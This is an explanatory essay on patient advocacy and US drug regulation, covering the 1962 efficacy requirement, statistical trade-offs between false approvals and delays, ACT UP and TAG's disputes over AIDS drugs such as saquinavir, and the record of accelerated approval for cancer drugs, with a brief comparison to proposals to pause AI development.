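# Patient advocacy and the politics of speeding up access to treatments

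## How drugs reach patients, and the two ways a regulator can be wrong

In drug regulation, patient advocacy is the effort by people with a disease, and by organisations that speak for them, to influence which treatments a government allows and how soon. A patient group here means any organisation that speaks publicly for people with a disease, whether or not patients run it. Such groups became influential in the United States in the 1980s, when AIDS activists pressed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell, to release experimental drugs to people who were dying. Right-to-try campaigners and families of children with rare diseases have since made similar demands. Other patients, along with many doctors and statisticians, have defended strict standards of evidence, because a drug that nobody has properly tested may not help the people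 who take it. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence, since halting AI development might also delay treatments.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug starts as a compound that scientists find or make. They test it in the laboratory and in animals to judge whether people can safely take it. Most compounds get no further. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) puts the number of compounds that fail at 5,000 to 10,000 for each approved drug. To begin human trials, a company must ask the FDA for permission and submit its animal results, manufacturing details and study plan. The agency has 30 days to respond. It can stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, though it rarely does.

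Human testing then runs through three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives rough numbers for each. In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug for several months so that researchers can find out how much the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2, which involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and gathers more safety data and early signs of benefit. About a third of the drugs in Phase 2 move on to Phase 3, which tests whether the drug helps, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Some 25 to 30% of drugs pass this phase. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

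The company then files a marketing application, and FDA staff review the safety and efficacy data before the agency decides whether to approve the drug. The process is slow and expensive. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial (the kind meant to settle whether a drug works), and an average time to market that "easily exceeds 7 years".

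In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence for most new medicines, the European Commission grants a licence that holds in every member state, and each country then decides which medicines it will pay for. A drug can therefore be licensed throughout the EU but available in only some member states.

### The 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works

Until 1962 an American company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not act within 60 days. That changed because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad had given to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the safety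 data were too thin. But the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* records 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law in October 1962. They required a company to prove a drug effective through "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies before selling it. They also required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly, whereas before, a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object. Oddly, the new law's best-known demand concerned efficacy, although thalidomide was a failure of safety and the FDA's Frances Kelsey had blocked it under the old law. The efficacy requirement also applied to drugs already on the market. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences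 to make a first evaluation of more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved for safety alone.

Critics later complained about the drawbacks of this protection. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1974 that the amendments had cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about 60% and delayed new drugs by two years or more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. The foundation, a conservative think tank, cited him while criticising the efficacy rule. The 60% figure does not show how many of the missing drugs would have worked.

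The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which the FDA took to mean two good trials (STAT, *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Since 1997, the FDA has been legally allowed to accept one trial plus other kinds of supporting evidence, and it has increasingly done so. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, new approvals were most often based on one study.

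In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, then the FDA's head of biologics and its commissioner, announced that the agency would require one pivotal trial by default. Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter thought the draft might require the agency to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies previously had to justify omitting one (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary has since resigned. The health secretary has just named Sara Brenner acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*), making her the third person to run the agency this year.

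What a trial measures matters as much as how many trials there are. A clinical endpoint records how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or a blood marker, stands in for those outcomes. Trials that use surrogates often need less time and fewer patients. The leukaemia drug imatinib won approval in 2001 on blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that national cancer statistics later showed the fall in deaths. But a drug can improve a surrogate without helping the patient. In the June draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA therefore prefers clinical endpoints where feasible, and asks companies that use a surrogate for scientific evidence linking it to real benefit.

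### Four things that "faster access" can mean

Campaigners and their critics often talk past each other because "faster access" covers several different requests.

One way to get drugs to patients sooner is to allow access before approval. Expanded access lets patients use an unapproved drug outside a trial, with permission from the FDA and the manufacturer. Right-to-try laws remove the need for the FDA's permission. Either way, the drug stays unapproved, and the company still has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it to other patients.

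Faster review shortens the time officials spend on a finished application. The 1962 law allowed 180 days. A recent voucher programme offers one-month reviews for products that serve "national interests", according to BioPharm International's *FDA Removes Two Study Requirement for New Drug Approval Process* (2026). In principle the company submits the same studies and the FDA applies the same standard, but haste carries risks. FDA staff told the news agency AP that the push for speed was adding to fear and confusion in a drug centre that had lost nearly 20% of its people.

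Approval on weaker evidence is a bigger step, because it reduces what a company must know about a drug before selling it. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate or early endpoint, and requires further trials, called confirmatory trials, to show whether patients benefit. Regulatory flexibility, the agency's willingness to accept smaller or less conventional studies as proof, is another example. The FDA would object to the word "weaker", since its draft requires substantial evidence for every approval. But the draft also allows "somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness" in some settings, and cites patients and caregivers who told the agency they would accept that trade-off.

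Approval lets a company sell a drug but does not require insurers to pay for it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, applies a different test from the FDA's, which is whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary". A patient group can therefore campaign successfully for a drug's approval, and its members may still be unable to afford it.

### The two errors

The regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug without anyone knowing its true value for certain. It can make a mistake by approving a drug that is ineffective or harmful, or by withholding one that works. Statisticians use similar categories for errors in the trial itself. A type I error, or false positive, occurs when a useless drug appears to work, and a type II error, or false negative, occurs when a trial misses a real benefit.

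Two numbers determine how often each error happens. The false-positive rate is the chance that a useless drug passes, and trials conventionally hold it to 2.5%. Power is the chance that an effective drug passes. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, the conventional threshold (given there as the equivalent two-sided 5%) is arbitrary and should in principle depend on the consequences of a wrong approval.

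Suppose companies bring 100 candidate drugs to the final test, and 20 of them work.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 20% |
| Working drugs approved, of 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Working drugs refused | 4 | 2 |
| Useless drugs approved, of 80 | 2 | 16 |
| Share of approved drugs that work | 89% | 53% |

The lenient test approves two more good drugs than the strict one, but also 14 more bad ones. Doctors could trust almost any drug approved under the strict test, whereas about half of those approved under the lenient test would be bad. On these numbers alone, the strict test looks like an easy choice.

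The strict test might also take two years longer, for example because it waits for survival data instead of a blood marker. If every approved drug stays in use until ten years after the lenient test would have ended, patients get 18 working drugs for ten years each under the lenient test, or 180 drug-years. Under the strict test they get 16 for eight years each, or 128 drug-years. Of the 52 drug-years lost, 32 are due to the delay and 20 to the two extra refusals.

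But the lenient test exposes patients to 160 drug-years of useless medicine and the strict test to 16, a difference of 144. Assuming each drug has the same number of users, the lenient test is better only if a year on a useless drug does less than about 36% as much harm as a year on a working drug does good (52 divided by 144). Without the delay, the figure would be 14%.

How strict a regulator should be therefore depends on the disease. A useless drug may do little harm to someone who has months to live and no other treatment, but a great deal to someone who gives up a good treatment to take it. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best false-positive rate for different diseases, using estimates of each disease's burden on patients. They put it at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, more than ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer,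 which is less deadly, they judged 2.5% too lenient.

The answer also depends on how many of the candidates work. If only five of the 100 did, the strict test would pass four good drugs and two or three bad ones, and the lenient test would pass four or five good ones and 19 bad. The debate over whether to require one trial or two is mainly about this proportion. Prasad and Makary grant that for inert substances a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but they argue that companies no longer test inert substances, because modern biology shows in advance which drugs are likely to work. In the original example, a second strict trial would remove nearly every bad drug but also cut the good ones from 16 to about 13. Prasad and Makary's argument is strong for diseases with one well-understood cause. It is harder to defend as a general claim because, according to the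 FDA's own guide, most drugs that reach phase 3 go no further, although companies drop some of those for commercial reasons.

The two errors also differ in how easily people can see the harm. Officials could identify and count the children harmed by thalidomide. When someone dies waiting for a drug, the death looks like any other death from the disease. Even if the drug later proves to cut mortality by a fifth, nobody can say which of the dead it would have saved. If the company gives up on the drug after a trial that wrongly came out negative, nobody will ever be able to estimate how many lives it would have saved. An official who fears blame therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying or rejecting a good one.

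Patient groups change that by presenting the regulator with living people who, they say, will die because of the delay. There is some evidence that this works. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. One of these, a 2002 analysis by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the advocacy groups for a disease were richer and the disease received more media coverage. But ten of the 15 studies mainly measured speed, and they provide much less evidence on whether pressure leads the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have rejected.

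### Pausing AI

An AI pause is a legally required or agreed halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability. A scientific-AI exemption would let AI for research, including medical research, continue during the pause. Some versions would cover only non-agentic AI, such as the proposed Scientist AI, which answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals or acting in the world. For patients, a pause could carry an opportunity cost, the loss of treatments they would otherwise have had, and its victims would be as hard to identify as those of a slow drug approval. Organised patients have argued about such losses in drug regulation for some forty years, and those arguments may offer clues about how they would respond to a pause. The comparison is limited because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never agreed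 to the risk.

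## AIDS activists' two demands: access and evidence

By the autumn of 1988, AIDS had killed about 45,000 Americans, and the FDA had approved one drug against HIV, zidovudine (AZT). It could cost $800 a month, and many patients could not tolerate it. People lived for about three years on average after an AIDS diagnosis, while a new drug took eight to ten years to get through human trials. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported at the time that some patients joined trials, a few got unapproved drugs through expanded access, and others bought what they could on an underground market.

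The FDA regulated all of these routes, which made it a target for ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a group that lesbian and gay activists had founded in New York in March 1987. Many gay men already distrusted official medicine. Levi points out in *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (1991) that they had opened their own clinics in many large cities 10 to 15 years before the epidemic. The Public Health Service, which included the FDA, enforced a ban on homosexual immigrants until 1990.

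### The protest of 11 October 1988

ACT UP trained its demonstrators before sending them to the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Its *FDA Action Handbook*, more than forty pages long, explained the law, the technical terms and the routes to approval, so that any demonstrator could argue the case to a reporter. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) lists the official demands. ACT UP wanted trials to admit a wider range of patients, insurers to pay for experimental treatments, and researchers to stop giving placebos to people with AIDS. It also wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, once studies had shown them to be safe and "theoretically effective".

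One activist summed up the group's position as "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to act faster. But the group's demand for approval went further, because a drug that should work in theory has not met the 1962 requirement for proof that it does. The movement contained both ideas from the start and split over them six years later.

Activists objected to placebos partly because they thought it unconscionable to give dummy pills to people who might die during the trial. Jim Eigo, one of the main writers of ACT UP's demands, also told The Nation that placebos were ruining the science. Three major trials had recently collapsed because too few people would enrol, and those who did enrol also took black-market drugs, which contaminated the results. ACT UP preferred to test experimental drugs against each other. The FDA replied that a placebo was the fastest way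 to find out whether a drug worked against a disease with no known cure.

Between 1,000 and 1,500 people came to Rockville. They lay on the steps under cardboard tombstones with epitaphs such as "I got the placebo", and chanted "We're the experts, let us in!" Police arrested about 175 of them.

The FDA later described the demonstration as sincere but "predicated on wrong assumptions". It had approved AZT in three and a half months, and said it was not holding back any promising antiviral drugs. If the FDA was right, faster approval would save few people until somebody found better drugs. ACT UP disagreed, and in its 1989 *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* it blamed needless deaths on lack of access to drugs of "known safety and very strong indications of efficacy".

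### What changed between 1988 and 1992

The FDA made its first concession in July 1988, before the protest. After activists complained about crackdowns on buyers' clubs, the agency's commissioner, Frank Young, allowed people with AIDS to import unapproved drugs for their own use. This helped patients who could afford foreign drugs and knew which ones to order, but it did little for the many drug users with HIV who struggled to get even basic care.

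Within days of the protest, the FDA announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second phase of trials, without waiting for the third. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatment, called it "a nickel when we needed a dollar". The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force thought it was the wrong reform. It wanted patients to get drugs while testing continued and feared that early approval would end the testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. Its head, Jeff Levi, warned that once a drug was on the market there was "little control over how it is dispensed".

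ACT UP's alternative was the parallel track, which Eigo and others first presented to government researchers in April 1988. When a drug entered its second phase of trials, the company would also supply it to people who could not join the trials and had no reasonable alternative. The trials would continue as before, and the drug would remain unapproved.

Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for AIDS research, at first opposed the parallel track. He feared that nobody would risk being randomly assigned a placebo if they could get the drug elsewhere. According to Levi, conversations with activists changed Fauci's mind. If only people who were ineligible for the trials could use the parallel track, it would take no volunteers away. It might even improve the trials, since patients who joined only to get the drug often broke the rules. Fauci endorsed the scheme in a speech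 in San Francisco in June 1989 without warning his superiors or the FDA. Young then told a reporter that he had been pushing for it just as hard.

The first drug released this way was didanosine, or ddI, which its manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, supplied before officials had finished writing the rules. About 16,000 people eventually took it outside the trials. In 1991 the FDA approved ddI based on patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A healthy person has more than 800 per microlitre of blood. Over eight weeks, patients who switched from AZT to ddI gained about 15 per microlitre, while those who stayed on AZT kept losing them. A year later the same trial confirmed that switching helped patients, though only modestly. Mark Harrington, an ACT UP member who had campaigned for the parallel track, came to regret how long this confirmation took. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*,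 a collection of documents from these years, Harrington (2001) argues that a much larger trial could have given drugs to the same people and produced an answer in six months instead of three years.

Activists also won a say in research. Eigo (2020), in *Ten Principles for a Healthcare Activism Aimed at Policy Change*, recalls that they wanted seats on every relevant committee, as "full partners" rather than observers. By June 1990 they had votes on the committees of Fauci's institute, according to a chronology in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, a sociologist's history of AIDS research, considers this the movement's most unusual feature. Other patient groups had lobbied for money, but AIDS activists became a rival source of expertise. Epstein adds that learning the experts' language also changed the activists.

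In 1992 the FDA turned the approach it had used for ddI into a general rule, called accelerated approval. The FDA could approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict real benefit, but the company had to promise confirmatory trials.

### Who else wanted faster approval

Industry and the White House had their own reasons for wanting some of this, though AIDS activists often get credit for all of it. Drug companies had complained about slow approvals for years. The President's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, chaired by Vice President George Bush, had urged the October 1988 rule, which came three weeks before Bush was elected president. The protest may have affected the timing, but officials could hardly have devised the policy in a few days. ACT UP led the attack on the rule. "We want the drug companies to be more accountable to the public, not less," Harrington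 told The Nation.

Activists accepted conservative help. "What liberal support is there?" one organiser asked. During the protest at the FDA, Peter Staley, a former bond trader, climbed the front of the building to hang a banner. That evening he appeared on CNN opposite the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan, who surprised him by agreeing that people with AIDS should be free to take whatever drug gave them hope. The Heritage Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute also backed deregulation.

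Eigo told a federal committee in May 1989 that ACT UP disagreed with "the radical deregulators of the right", who would abolish the efficacy requirement and flood the market with safe but useless drugs. Some activists were closer to the deregulators' position. Reason's *Uneasy Access* (1992) reported that a new Californian group, Direct Action for Treatment Access, was backing a Republican congressman's bill to make the FDA approve drugs for life-threatening diseases on less evidence.

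Activists' claim to credit is strongest for the changes that gave patients access to unapproved drugs or a voice in research. Activists invented the parallel track, and many researchers resisted it. But Levi found that companies and senior FDA officials liked it as a step towards lighter regulation. Earlier marketing approval is harder to credit to activists alone, because industry and the Bush administration also wanted it. Harrington suspected that Bush's interest in deregulation had helped to produce the 1992 rule.

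### Concorde and the trouble with CD4 counts

Accelerated approval depended on CD4 counts predicting how patients would fare. The first drug approved this way was zalcitabine, or ddC, from the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche. Harrington sat on the FDA's advisory panel as the community's representative and saw no evidence that ddC was safe or effective. He still voted to approve it for use with AZT, because most activists wanted it and patients had so few options. Roche promised follow-up studies but did not carry them out. In 1993 a government-funded trial found that, in patients who had already taken AZT, adding ddC was no better than AZT alone.

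The Concorde trial did more damage, because it cast doubt on the surrogate itself. British and French researchers recruited 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. They gave 877 of them AZT immediately. The other 872 took a placebo and started AZT only if they fell ill or, later in the trial, if their CD4 counts stayed low. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what, and the researchers followed the patients for a median of 3.3 years.

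The organisers announced preliminary results in April 1993 and published the full report in *The Lancet* a year later. After three months the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group, and a gap persisted for the rest of the trial. Early AZT looked like a success on CD4 counts alone, but after three years 92% of the immediate group were alive, against 94% of the deferred group, a difference that chance could explain. In each group, 18% had developed AIDS or died.

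Concorde showed that starting AZT early gave no lasting advantage, even though it raised the CD4 count, which regulators were using to judge new drugs. It did not show that AZT was useless, because many people in the deferred group eventually took it. Other trials also cast doubt on that measure. In July 1994 activists showed FDA officials an analysis by the statistician Thomas Fleming of 16 randomised trials of AZT and similar drugs. A rise in CD4 counts was accompanied by longer survival in only two of them.

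### The split over saquinavir

By then Roche had a more promising drug, saquinavir. It was the first of the protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. AZT, ddI and ddC all block a different enzyme, so combining the two types of drug might suppress the virus much better.

In May 1994 researchers reported on a 24-week trial of saquinavir in 302 people who had already taken AZT. CD4 counts rose by at least 25 cells or 25% in 63% of patients who took saquinavir, AZT and ddC together, compared with 33% of those who took only AZT and ddC. Two patients died, both in a third group that took saquinavir and AZT. Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval even though the trial was too small to show whether saquinavir delayed illness or death, and fewer than 100 people had taken the three-drug combination.

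On 16 June 1994 the Treatment Action Group (TAG), founded by former ACT UP members, wrote to ask the FDA not to invite the application yet. Members of three other AIDS organisations also signed the letter. David Kessler, Young's successor as FDA commissioner, met the activists that July. Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, called their request "an extraordinary plea".

TAG's letter described a "deadly double bind" for patients offered a drug whose benefit, if any, nobody had measured. Patients who refused it might lose months of life if it worked, and patients who took it would waste money and risk harm if it was no better than a placebo. Approval could make the problem permanent, because doctors running later trials might feel obliged to compare new protease inhibitors with saquinavir without knowing whether saquinavir worked. After ddC, TAG also did not trust Roche to do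 the promised studies once it was selling saquinavir.

TAG proposed a "large, simple trial" comparing two doses of saquinavir with a placebo in people with CD4 counts below 500. Participants could also take any approved HIV drugs they wanted, so nobody would have to go untreated. Patients with counts below 50, or for whom every standard drug had failed, would get saquinavir through a separate programme. According to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, TAG wanted 18,000 participants and wanted the study to last two to five years.

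The trial had to be huge because TAG expected the benefit to be modest. One of Roche's own planned studies assumed that 25% of patients on the older drug would get worse or die within a year, and that saquinavir would roughly halve this. By the standard formula, a study needs about 180 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting such an effect. But the only earlier trial to show a benefit in similar patients had found a reduction of about 15%, which takes about 2,650 patients per group to detect. A smaller study could easily miss a drug that would save thousands of lives across the epidemic.

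Staley, who had helped to found TAG, made the moral case in POZ. As a well-informed gay white man with a specialist doctor, he could make educated guesses about new drugs. Patients in public clinics in Newark or Miami mostly got AZT until they could no longer take it or died, because their doctors ignored drugs that had no proven benefit. Staley argued that early approval without evidence gave these patients no real access. He asked patients like himself to give up some immediate and hypothetical benefit for the sake of everyone with HIV.

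Many activists were furious. More than 50 organisations defended accelerated approval, and an anonymous circular called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) reported that Delaney wanted protease inhibitors approved as quickly as possible, even if nobody would really know how well they worked. "There's a space in my medicine cabinet," said Jeff Getty of ACT UP's San Francisco chapter, who had been expecting a protease inhibitor by November.

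Their main argument was that some patients had little time left. A person whose immune system had collapsed might die before a two-year trial produced results, but a weak drug might keep that person alive until a better one arrived. TAG's separate programme was meant for such patients, but Roche had not agreed to run it and, given its record on ddC, seemed unlikely to. BioWorld reported that many activists at an FDA hearing in September also warned that a higher standard would discourage companies from developing AIDS drugs at all. Activists had fought for years to get accelerated approval, and Delaney's supporters did not want to give the FDA a reason to retreat from it.

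The two sides disagreed less than the insults suggested. *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee* (Cox, Davidson and colleagues, 1994), written for the hearing, firmly supported earlier and broader access to experimental treatments. TAG would accept CD4 counts as grounds for accelerated approval if a trial that could measure real benefit was already well under way. FDA officials promised to keep approving AIDS drugs rapidly, according to BioCentury's *FDA's perspective on rapid review for AIDS drugs* (1994). Later, TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's treatment committee jointly petitioned for expanded access to saquinavir, a step POZ described as a truce.

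Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial, but it expanded one of its main studies from 1,500 to about 3,000 people and eventually opened an expanded access programme. It applied for approval in late summer 1995. TAG judged that Roche had substantially met its conditions and supported the application, and the FDA approved saquinavir that December. Harrington gives TAG part of the credit for the delay. Staley thought the letter had turned out to be unnecessary, because the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too soon.

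### What the protease inhibitors showed

Two stronger protease inhibitors reached the market within about three months. Abbott had tested one of them, ritonavir, in people with advanced AIDS, using a design from TAG in which patients took ritonavir or a placebo along with any older drugs they chose. In February 1996 the company announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months. The FDA granted it full approval almost at once. The other drug, Merck's indinavir, received accelerated approval soon afterwards, based on laboratory measurements alone.

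Ritonavir supported TAG's view that a trial could measure survival without delaying a good drug, while saquinavir supported its worries about approving drugs too quickly. Only about 4% of each saquinavir dose reached the bloodstream, and Roche had not established the highest dose patients could tolerate. A Stanford study reported before approval that higher doses worked better, but Roche sold the lower dose. Weak doses let the virus develop resistance, possibly to other protease inhibitors as well.

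A later trial tested this in 72 people who had taken saquinavir for an average of more than two years. Among those who switched to indinavir, the amount of virus in the blood fell by about three-quarters, compared with 99% or more in many other people starting protease inhibitors. Harrington argues that if the FDA had approved saquinavir in 1994, thousands would have taken it, developed resistance and lost the benefit of the better drugs. This argument is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group of people who had never taken a protease inhibitor, so it cannot show how many would have been harmed.

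Later results also supported the other side. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, even at its poor dose, prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease when they took it with ddC. The encouraging laboratory results had correctly suggested a benefit. Indinavir's had too, and a large trial later confirmed that it prolonged life. Researchers could now measure the virus in the blood directly, and the new drugs suppressed it so strongly that their effect was hard to miss.

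The main reason for recruiting 18,000 people was Staley's warning that patients might have to rely on modest drugs for another ten years, but better drugs arrived in less than two. Had TAG's trial begun in late 1994, they would have arrived before it finished, and many participants would have spent the months until then on a placebo added to older drugs that barely worked. James Driscoll of Direct Action for Treatment Access said in POZ's *Protease Inhibited* that activists had known about saquinavir's faults and "felt that low-dose was better than nothing". Steve Visscher, a New Yorker who improved greatly on saquinavir with two other drugs, said that he might have died waiting for the next drug.

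Neither side could have known in 1994 how good the next drugs would be. TAG's plan made more sense if drugs were going to improve slowly than if a breakthrough was close, in which case early approval was the better policy. For patients near death, the access camp probably had the better argument, since resistance to a future drug matters little to someone who will not live to take it. Healthier patients had more to lose from taking a weak drug too soon.

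### The argument over ACT UP's legacy

In a 2023 article in The Nation, *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, Gregg Gonsalves, who signed the 1994 letter, argues that today's patient groups remember the slogan "drugs into bodies" but forget the other half of the campaign, whose mantra became "Access AND answers". Gonsalves has HIV and has taken the new drugs since 1996. He agrees that the FDA of the 1980s was too slow, but says it was not the only obstacle, because most of the drugs that companies were testing did not work well enough. He thus accepts much of what the FDA said in 1988.

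Gonsalves writes that one of the great regrets of his life is that deregulators adopted ACT UP's claim that the FDA was killing patients. Companies had wanted weaker standards for years but lacked an emotional argument for them. Gonsalves thinks many patient groups now supply that argument, some out of desperation and others in "outright collusion with drug companies". He cites their support for the Promising Pathway Act, a bill to let companies sell drugs on less evidence. In his view, permission to sell is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials, so if the agency grants permission too early, it may never learn whether the drug works.

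His remedy is to revive the parallel track on a large scale, so that patients get drugs free while the trials continue. But companies have to agree to it, and they say they cannot afford to. Sharp (1997) was already complaining that such programmes were disappearing, as companies delayed them and admitted fewer and fewer patients. Accelerated approval may have contributed, since a company that can start selling a drug early has less reason to give it away.

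Those who claim ACT UP's legacy for faster approval can point out that its members marched on the FDA shouting "Release the drugs now", and that its official demands included approval for drugs that were only theoretically effective. In 2020 the Cato Institute praised the protest for turning the blame on an agency that seemed to be "twiddling its fingers while thousands died". When TAG called for more evidence in 1994, most of the AIDS groups that took a public position opposed it. Gonsalves is right that ACT UP's leading experts never wanted to abolish the efficacy requirement. But he was in the minority in 1994, and the activists who put access first have as good a claim to the movement's history as he does. Visscher, one of the patients they were fighting for, accepted in 1996 that a drug released so quickly might later prove to have horrible side effects, and said he was "willing to take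 that chance".

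## Accelerated approval and what it has delivered

In *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, Karas describes the rule, which grew out of the AIDS campaigns, as a social compromise in which patients get promising drugs early if the company promises to run trials later. By June 2023 the FDA had granted accelerated approval to more than 300 drugs, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. That record is long enough to check how often companies kept their promise and what patients gained in the meantime.

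### What the company gets and what it owes

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the FDA to consider how severe and rare a disease is, and whether patients have other treatments. The agency's rules also require the drug to offer a meaningful advantage over those treatments. Instead of a surrogate endpoint, the company can use an early clinical one, such as fewer relapses in the first year of a disease that disables people over decades.

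The National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient group, argues that accelerated approval simply lets the FDA accept a different type of data. That is correct for the surrogate, because the company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug changes it. But whether that change will improve patients' health is a matter of judgement. The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) acknowledges that patients may suffer side effects from a drug that turns out not to help them. The agency may also know less about rare or delayed harms, since the early trials are often small and short.

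In return, the company normally has to report on the progress of its confirmatory trial about every 180 days. It must also send the FDA its advertising, and the drug's label must describe what remains uncertain. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA grants full approval. The agency can withdraw approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if the trial fails, if other evidence shows the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

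### The 2022 reform

For thirty years the FDA could approve a drug before the confirmatory trial had started, and it often did. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA eventually converted to full approval. In 21 of them the trial had not begun at the time of accelerated approval, and conversion took a median of 5.6 years, compared with 2.8 years when the trial was already running. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so the early start probably does not explain the whole difference.

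Congress changed the rules in December 2022, after the FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, drew attention to them. The FDA can now require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the day it approves the drug, and these may include recruitment targets and a completion date. If it doesn't require a trial, it must explain why on its website. The law also created a council to keep the FDA's use of accelerated approval consistent, according to AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It*.

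The law also set out a quicker way to withdraw a drug, but the FDA must still give notice and reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, invite public comments and publish a response to them. The company can also ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter. The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had suggested it might shorten lives. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and ordered it in February 2024.

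Congress rejected a stronger measure, a bill by the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the bill would have made accelerated approvals expire automatically unless companies confirmed a benefit. A company would have had until a year after the target date for its trial, or five years after approval, to do so. Under the present law, an unproven drug stays on sale until the FDA acts.

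The rules may soon change again. In February 2026 Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator who chairs the Senate health committee, published proposals to reform the FDA. They include using accelerated approval more widely outside cancer, according to Manatt's *Senate HELP Committee Releases Report on Proposed FDA Reforms*. The law that lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs expires in September 2027, and Brossi, Werner and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that its replacement could change the rules on accelerated approval.

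### How the cancer drugs turned out

In the best-known study of the results, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff used public records to trace the 129 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023. One drug can have several approvals because the FDA approves each use separately. The researchers looked most closely at the 46 approvals granted by the end of 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up.

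Only 20 of those 46 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Another 19 had not, and the remaining seven still had no results after a median of 6.3 years. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine got it without a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better.

That was possible because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. Of the 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives before the cancer grows or spreads), and seven on how many tumours shrank. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Some of these drugs may still help, because a trial can miss a gain in survival if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug, and a patient may value a delay in the cancer's growth for its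 own sake.

Tibau and colleagues covered a longer period and found a similar split.

| | Liu and colleagues | Tibau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer approvals followed | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 166, from 1992 to 2022 |
| Converted to full approval | 63% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% |
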